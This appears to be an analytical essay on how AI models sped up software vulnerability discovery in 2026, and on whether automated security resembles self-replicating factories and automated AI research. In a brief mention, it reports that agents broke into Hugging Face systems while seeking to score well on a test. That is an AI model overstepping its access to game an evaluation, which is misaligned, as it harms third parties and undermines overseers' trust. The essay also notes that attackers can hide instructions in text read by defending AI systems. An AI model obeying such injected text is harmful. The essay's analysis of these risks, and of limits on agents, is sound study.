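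| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 finds marked as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, which transfers data | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | At least 18 |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

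These are counts of flaws that people found and published. Most of the flaws were probably in the software already, so the rise doesn't mean that software suddenly got worse. It also doesn't prove that AI found them all. For Firefox and Microsoft, few entries credit AI, though finders don't have to mention it. People were also searching harder, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of its Claude Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws. METR warns that AI agents gathered and analysed the data and that mistakes probably remain.

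The number of the most serious flaws also rose, though less than the number of other flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making programs faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a speed-up. Yet optimisation also has good automatic checks, because a computer can time a program or count its wins. Automatic checks therefore can't fully explain the boom in vulnerabilities.

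METR's suggested reasons include heavier spending on security, and AI companies' secrecy about their optimisation work. Another possible reason is that old software contains many flaws that nobody had looked for carefully. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, wrote in April that some newly reported bugs were more than ten years old. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, have been looking for ways to make the same program faster all along. If old flaws explain much of the boom, discoveries will slow down once defenders have worked through them.

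### Too many reports for the maintainers

A small group of maintainers, often volunteers, looks after each open-source program and decides which changes to accept. The curl project, led by Daniel Stenberg, for years paid a bounty to outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. It ended the scheme in early 2026 because, LWN reports, it was getting too many worthless reports written with AI.

The reports then improved, but maintainers had more of them to check. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all reports now involved AI and that most were very good. They were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. Between 15 and 16 per cent described a confirmed vulnerability, so maintainers had to study six or seven reports to find each one. Many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs, which also take time to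 fix. Maintainers of about thirty other projects told Stenberg the same in what he called an unscientific poll.

In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, companies use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source programs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down, according to longform.social. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to sort the findings, report them, and design and release repairs, as quoted in *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026).

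Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 repairs, or 0.8 per cent of all findings. That percentage understates the repair work, because nine in ten findings had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,500 that had, about 8 per cent had a confirmed repair, and nearly 10 per cent had been withdrawn as false alarms or for other reasons.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds something "fishy" in Anthropic's data, because so few flaws had fixes and the company would not release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The British trial partly supports him on this, as its organisers concluded that many leading models scan code about equally well when used within a well-designed process.

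Sorting findings by importance takes the time of the people who are hardest to replace. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its own computer platform for weaknesses. Of the three methods AISI tried, asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall, because the model rated many harmless issues as high or critical severity and only experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. Some of the reported flaws were compromises the engineers had made deliberately.

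### Late repairs and hard decisions

A repair protects a computer only after the owner installs it. In 2025 Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly security report, studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to have used. According to CyberScoop, the median time to repair such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully repaired 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent.

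The 43 days appear to start when an organisation detects the flaw, so the delay since the software maker released the repair could be longer. Even 43 days is far longer than the 45 minutes that the systems in DARPA's final took to write a repair. Suppose that developers need 30 days to write a repair and owners then take 43 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing time to 45 minutes, the total falls only from 73 days to about 43.

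Owners have reasons to delay updates, which can break other software or require a restart. A hospital can't restart its equipment in the middle of an operation. Phones and browsers can update themselves partly because a bad update usually does less harm to them. The workload is also growing. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to repair rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, before most of this year's surge in discoveries.

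While owners wait, they have to watch for intruders. AISI's exercise also tested this, because an AI agent was trying to break into a copy of the platform with the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it. OpenAI did worse in July, when it learned from Hugging Face that its own agents had broken in there.

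Someone also has to decide whether an alarm justifies shutting a system down. Suppose that taking a payment service offline for a day costs £1 million, and that an intruder left alone would do £10 million of damage. If going offline would prevent all of that damage, it is worth doing only when the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. A computer can do that sum and cut the connection in a second. But people have to put a price on the outage, which is difficult if a hospital system is involved and surgery would be cancelled, and they have to take responsibility for the result. If the shutdown were fully automatic, an attacker could take the service offline just by setting off the alarm.

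### Attackers get the same tools

A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and AISI measures how far models can get in an attack. In its main test, a model attacks a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

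A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before.

AISI also tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both new models beat that trend, but AISI couldn't measure by how much because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

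The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. The models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the tests can't show whether it could beat good defences.

Even a repair can help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw. According to Anthropic, people who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before they publish it, or about 45 days after a repair comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. The median organisation in Verizon's study would take nearly all of those 45 days to update.

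Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, considers a week or two a reasonable time for releasing a security repair, but he saw that the real grace period can be much shorter. Willison (2026) relates that a website was receiving probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared the repair for discussion. Madhavapeddy also found that his own agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passes on the conclusion that open-source projects will need new ways of handling security repairs.

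Better tools on both sides don't simply cancel out. Suppose an attacker and a defender are searching for the same flaw, and each has the same fixed chance of finding it on any day. Once the defender finds it, a repair follows at once, but owners need time to install it. The attacker wins by finding the flaw before the repair is in place:

| Average search time on each side | Time to install the repair | Chance that the attacker wins |
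|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 43 days | 57 per cent |
| 30 days | 43 days | 88 per cent |
| 30 days | 1 day | 52 per cent |

When both sides search for flaws ten times as fast but installation still takes 43 days, the defender is worse off, because that is now long enough for most attackers to succeed. Faster installation brings the odds back to nearly even. On these assumptions, a defender would gain more from installing updates faster than from a better tool for finding flaws.

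Attackers ignore most flaws, whereas the example assumes that somebody wants to attack every one. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate. But for the flaws that attackers use, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80 within a year. Attacks can also be discovered long after they happen, so both the rate and the median time may get worse.

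### Whether defenders win in the long run

Optimists point out that a program contains a limited number of flaws. According to a reader's comment on Stenberg's post, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote after trying Mythos Preview that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. Mozilla also reported no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Defenders have a lasting advantage because they can check new code before they release it, when attackers usually can't see it. The HAProxy developer expects a few busy months, then fewer bugs and urgent updates than before. Others expect a plateau within a few years, as happened with fuzzing.

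Stenberg is less sure, because developers keep adding flaws when writing new features and even when fixing old bugs. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and its developers repair half of the existing flaws each year. The number settles at 200, where repairs balance new flaws, instead of falling to zero. If checks before release stop nine out of ten new flaws, it settles at 20. The defects are finite at any moment, but how many remain depends on how fast new code arrives and how well developers check it. AI is also making new code much easier to write.

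Both sides may be right about different software. A browser with a large paid team and automatic updates could become much harder to attack than it is today, but attackers can choose other targets. Using AI to find a flaw in a small program won't help if its only maintainer has stopped answering email, and a fix won't protect a clinic that installs it a year late.

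## Where the comparison between automated security and automated production breaks down

Security teams and factories both hand skilled work to machines. Using factories to predict what will happen in security leads to a reassuring conclusion, but reasoning in the other direction leads to an alarming one.

### The reassuring argument and the alarming argument

The reassuring argument runs as follows:

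1. Companies have automated factory work for decades, and some factories run for weeks without staff.
2. The machines in those factories have not revolted.
3. Automated security also means handing human work to machines.
4. Conclusion: automated security is safe too.

The alarming argument runs the other way:

1. Software already finds and repairs flaws in other software with little help.
2. A factory is also a system that machines could run and repair.
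3. Conclusion: factories will soon run and multiply by themselves.

Both lists are reconstructions, but several writers supply parts of them. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) warned of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers", in which attacks become too fast for people to handle. One of their examples was XBOW, an AI company that submitted more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months to HackerOne, a site for reporting them, and topped its US rankings. They also imagined a "self-healing network", where organisations' own AI agents find and repair flaws in running software without waiting for its makers. They called all of this speculation, and they did not extend it to factories.

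Binder comes closer to the alarming argument. His essay on the industrial explosion opens with recent AI achievements, including hacking skills so strong that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and then turns to factories that multiply. But he mentions hacking only to show how fast AI is improving. He bases his growth forecast on tables of what industries buy from each other, so it would be no more or less sound if AI systems were bad at security.

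Some programmers already describe their own work as a factory. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy 2026) presents StrongDM's "Software Factory", where people are not allowed to write or review code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison 2026) compares it to a "Dark Factory", a term taken from Dan Shapiro. The team's software controls who can use which online services, and Willison says security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

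### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument from analogy infers from known similarities between two things that they share a further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. These similarities lend the conclusion very little support, since a lifeless planet can also orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

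Counting similarities is therefore a poor test, as some British court cases show. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but that resemblance did not affect who was liable.

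The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the features the two things share are causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two things don't differ in any essential way. Paul Bartha later added that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. On his account, we first work out what produces the result in the familiar case, then check whether the new case lacks anything critical to producing it.

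Hesse's causal condition is slightly too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with laboratory electricity, and from this he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. His guess was reasonable, even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. But he also called for an experiment to test it. Nobody can yet run such a test on a self-multiplying factory, so it matters more to know what makes automated security work and whether factories have it too.

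### Attackers adapt, but materials do not

A machine that cuts steel works on much the same material every day, so if it spoils 1 per cent of its parts today, it will probably spoil about 1 per cent next month, apart from wear that an engineer can measure. A security system, however, faces people who study it to find its weak points. If it misses 1 per cent of attacks, an attacker who can try 300 different ones has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and can then use that attack against everybody with the same system.

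In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) expects attackers to adapt even if AI removes nearly every flaw. They could deceive users, steal passwords or exploit things a system allows but its designers never thought of. They could also manipulate the defending AI systems, for example by hiding instructions in the text those systems read. He doubts that anyone knows whether developers can ever fully prevent such manipulation.

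The reassuring argument overlooks that the good record of factory machines comes from places where, for the most part, nobody was trying to make them fail. An AI system that controlled a factory over the internet would lose some of that advantage, since an attacker could try to manipulate it too.

### From 1 to 1,000 security agents

The two kinds of automation differ most in copying. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives the costs of ARTEMIS, an AI system that tries to break into networks so that their owners can fix the weaknesses it finds. One version cost $291.47 for a test, or $18.21 an hour, which implies about 16 hours of work. Another version cost $59 an hour and found a similar number of vulnerabilities. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week.

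An ARTEMIS system includes a supervisor, sub-agents that probe different targets at the same time, and a module that sorts the findings. If the whole system counts as one security agent, running a 16-hour test with each of 1,000 agents would cost about $291,000 in total.

Starting more copies of a program could take seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a service called Lambda that can add 1,000 copies every ten seconds. According to AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*, a customer can run 1,000 at once by default and can ask for more. Lambda normally stops each copy after 15 minutes, so a 16-hour test would have to run in stages or on a different service.

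Those ten seconds cover only the program that directs each agent. The language model behind it runs on AI chips, and the new agents have to wait if the model's provider has none to spare. Copying seems to take almost no resources because factories have already made the computers. Existing chips may be able to run a thousand agents, but probably not a billion.

### From 1 to 1,000 machine tools

Feynman's unbuilt Autofac, the self-copying box of machine tools, provides a rough comparison. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, he estimates that making each copy would take five weeks, 60 kilograms of castings, electronics and other parts, and 3 kilowatts of continuous power. If none broke down, one Autofac would become 1,024 after ten doublings, or 50 weeks. He expects each to make at least seven copies before it wears out. Even if every one broke down right after its seventh copy,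 about 1,000 would still be working after 50 weeks.

The other 999 Autofacs would need about 60 tonnes of inputs. Each weighs 50 kilograms, so about 10 of those tonnes would end up as scrap and used lubricant. Making each copy would use around 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $250 a copy, or about $250,000 in total. Feynman expects electricity to be a large part of the cost but gives no price for the materials, the electronics or the first machine.

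| | 1,000 security agents | 1,000 Autofacs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get there from one | Ten seconds, if enough chips are free | 50 weeks |
| Money | $291,000 for a 16-hour test by each | $250,000 for electricity, plus materials and electronics |
| New physical inputs | None, while existing computers have room | About 60 tonnes |
| What the buyer has afterwards | The test results | 1,000 machines |
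| Basis for the figures | Measured costs and a commercial service | One engineer's estimates for an unbuilt design |

The Autofacs would take about three million times as long to reach 1,000, even on Feynman's hopeful assumptions. Ordinary machine tools would probably be even slower, and Binder notes that the tools needed to build more robots are already in short supply.

In one respect, though, machine tools scale better than security agents. A thousand machine tools can make a thousand times as many parts as one, but security agents may repeat each other's work. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw. One agent finds 5 on average, ten agents find about 33, and a thousand find all 50. The thousand agents cost a thousand times as much as one but find only ten times as many flaws. The owner would do better to spread them over many programs.

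### Quick tests and slow tests

The StrongDM team needed a way to check code that nobody reads. According to Willison, its agents built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs. Simulated users test the new software on these imitations thousands of times an hour, including in situations that would be dangerous on the real services. The team often keeps the test scenarios where the coding agents can't see them, so that the agents can't write code just to pass the tests.

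A factory can also check some things quickly, such as using a measuring machine to find out within minutes whether a part is the right size. But an engineer may have to run a bearing for months to find out whether it lasts a year. Even building a new mechanical prototype commonly takes a month or two. If Feynman's engineers learned one lesson from each generation of Autofac, they would learn about ten a year.

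Quick tests are a large part of why automated security advanced so fast, and factories have fewer of them, which counts against the alarming argument. Better simulations could narrow the gap if they matched reality closely enough. Software has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a program could pass every test on StrongDM's imitation of Slack and still fail on the real Slack.

Schneier thinks quick testing could decide whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. If AI could test each repair on an accurate copy of an organisation's systems, the organisation could install the repair sooner. But he is less confident that AI will learn to repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since repairing one often requires understanding the whole system.

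### Repairs don't make more repairers

A machine tool that makes another machine tool increases the capacity to make more, so the next round goes faster. Self-multiplying production needs this feedback, and automated repair lacks it. When a security agent repairs a flaw, the program becomes safer and the agent has one fewer flaw to find. The alarming argument is therefore mistaken in treating automated repair as an early form of self-multiplying production.

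A computer worm is an attack that spreads from each machine it infects, so it resembles a self-copying factory more closely than any defensive tool does. But it stops spreading once owners repair the flaw it relies on.

### Mistakes that people can undo

If an update breaks a program, engineers can often restore the previous version within minutes. A machine that cuts a part wrongly leaves scrap, and a robot that moves at the wrong moment can injure someone. Trial and error therefore does much more damage in a factory than in software, which is another reason to expect factories to automate more slowly than security did.

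Some security mistakes are permanent, however. Nobody can take back stolen medical records, and restoring a hospital's computers doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose operation was delayed. Engineers also have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. An agent that wrongly judges a flaw harmless may leave it unfixed for years without anything appearing to go wrong.

### How much authority the machines have

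A traditional factory robot controls its own arm and perhaps a conveyor belt. It can injure anyone within reach, but it can't read the company's email or open a bank account. A security agent may need to read every file, change running programs and disconnect computers, because an intruder could be anywhere. The most serious problem with the reassuring argument is that factory machines have been safe partly because they could do so little, and a security agent with the same limits would be useless for much of its job.

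A self-healing network would give agents even more authority, since they would change software made by other companies. Schneier says this would require new licence agreements, because software makers currently decide when to release repairs. It would also be unclear who was liable if an agent's repair caused damage.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the same problem about StrongDM. The law generally assumes that somebody looked at the work, but at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the imitation service used in the test. Like the buyer of the ginger beer, a customer would have little chance to examine the product. The company chose to work this way, so it can hardly disclaim responsibility, but a court might struggle to trace a particular fault to one person's decision.

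Automated factories could come to resemble automated security in this respect. Feynman's Autofacs would share most of their software, and each answer from a human helper would go to all of them. This would save money and spread improvements quickly, but it would also let one fault or successful attack affect a thousand small factories at once. The safety record of separate machines on separate factory floors would then be a poor guide to the risk.

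| Difference | Automated security | Automated production | Argument it weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machines work against | People who change their methods | Materials that behave the same way each time | Reassuring |
| Making a copy | Seconds, if chips are free | Five weeks and 60 kilograms for an Autofac | Alarming |
| Testing | Often seconds or minutes | Minutes for a part's size, months for wear | Alarming |
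| Effect of success | Fewer flaws left to repair | More machines, which can make more | Alarming |
| Mistakes | Often reversible, except for leaks and outages | Scrap or injury | Alarming |
| Authority | Access to many systems | Usually one machine or production line | Reassuring |

### Bottlenecks move in both

The comparison does hold in one important way. In both security and production, when machines take over one step, the slowest remaining step limits the whole process.

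In security, machines can now write fixes in minutes, but installing them is still slow. An official at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to fix a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Those averages are longer than Verizon's median of 43 days, which covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

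At StrongDM, by contrast, once agents wrote all the code, the hard part was finding out whether it worked. The company's rule of thumb is to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. He says the method interests him far less at that price, since the company would need products profitable enough to pay for it.

Feynman's plan runs into one bottleneck after another. Once the Autofacs can copy themselves, they need more electricity, so he has them build windmills. Then they need steel. He guesses that the smallest practical steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. If their number doubled every five weeks, 1,000 Autofacs would outgrow the mill in about 20 weeks. They would then need more mills, as well as a growing supply of electronics from outside.

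Design can be a bottleneck in manufacturing too. In a 2025 addendum to *Toward deep automation*, Drexler cites a BBC report about a Chinese company that wanted to sell a chess-playing robot, but the robot arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000. The company says it used AI to help with the engineering and cut the cost to $1,000. This is a single company's claim about its own product, but it suggests that AI could make production cheaper without doing any of the physical work.

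The alarming argument relies on the speed of a single automated step, which is a poor guide to the speed of the whole process. But a bottleneck doesn't prove that growth will stop, because engineers can try to automate the next step too. Binder expects the time needed to introduce AI workers to delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. That is plausible only if AI can do nearly all the remaining work, which experience with automated security can't establish.

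### AI research lies between them

Automated AI research shares features with both security and production. Like a security agent, an automated AI researcher is a program that a company can copy in seconds. It can also add to the capacity for further production, as a machine tool does in a self-multiplying factory, because a better AI system may be a better researcher.

The experiments make the process more physical because they need chips, and so do the AI researchers. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each researcher uses one, and each experiment uses 100 for a week. With 1,000 researchers, the company can run 90 experiments a week. With 5,000 researchers, it can run only 50, because the extra researchers use 4,000 chips that could have run experiments. Buying more chips would ease this trade-off, but factories have to make them.

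AI research also has both quick and slow tests. If a large training run fails, the company keeps its code but loses weeks of chip time, much as a factory loses metal when it cuts a part incorrectly.

The models being tested can also behave more like opponents than like a factory's materials. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke into other computers while looking for ways to do well on a test. AI researchers may therefore need some of a security team's suspicion. Their agents may also have access to the company's code and computers, giving them far more authority than a robot arm has.

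Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory can produce as much as the first, whereas a second AI researcher may repeat the first one's work. New ideas also get harder to find, and Binder's calculation for factories doesn't depend on them. Self-multiplying industry might therefore be easier to keep going once it existed. But self-improving software looks easier to start, because an AI company already has the programs, the chips and the people to do whatever the programs can't, while Binder's factories need robots that can do nearly all physical work.

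The reassuring argument is no more convincing for AI research. Factory machines stayed safe with fixed tasks and little authority, but research agents have open-ended tasks and more authority. A company could copy some of the factory limits by restricting which networks its agents can reach and how many chips they can use, and by making sure people can stop them. The factory record is a reason to adopt such limits, but it isn't evidence that agents would be safe without them.

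The alarming argument is stronger when applied to AI research than to factories. Finding flaws in code and improving AI software both involve reading code, changing it and running tests, so success at one is reasonable evidence that machines can do much of the other. It is weak evidence about large experiments and even weaker evidence about steel mills. A single machine shop that built most of another one without a machinist would be better evidence about whether factories will soon multiply by themselves.
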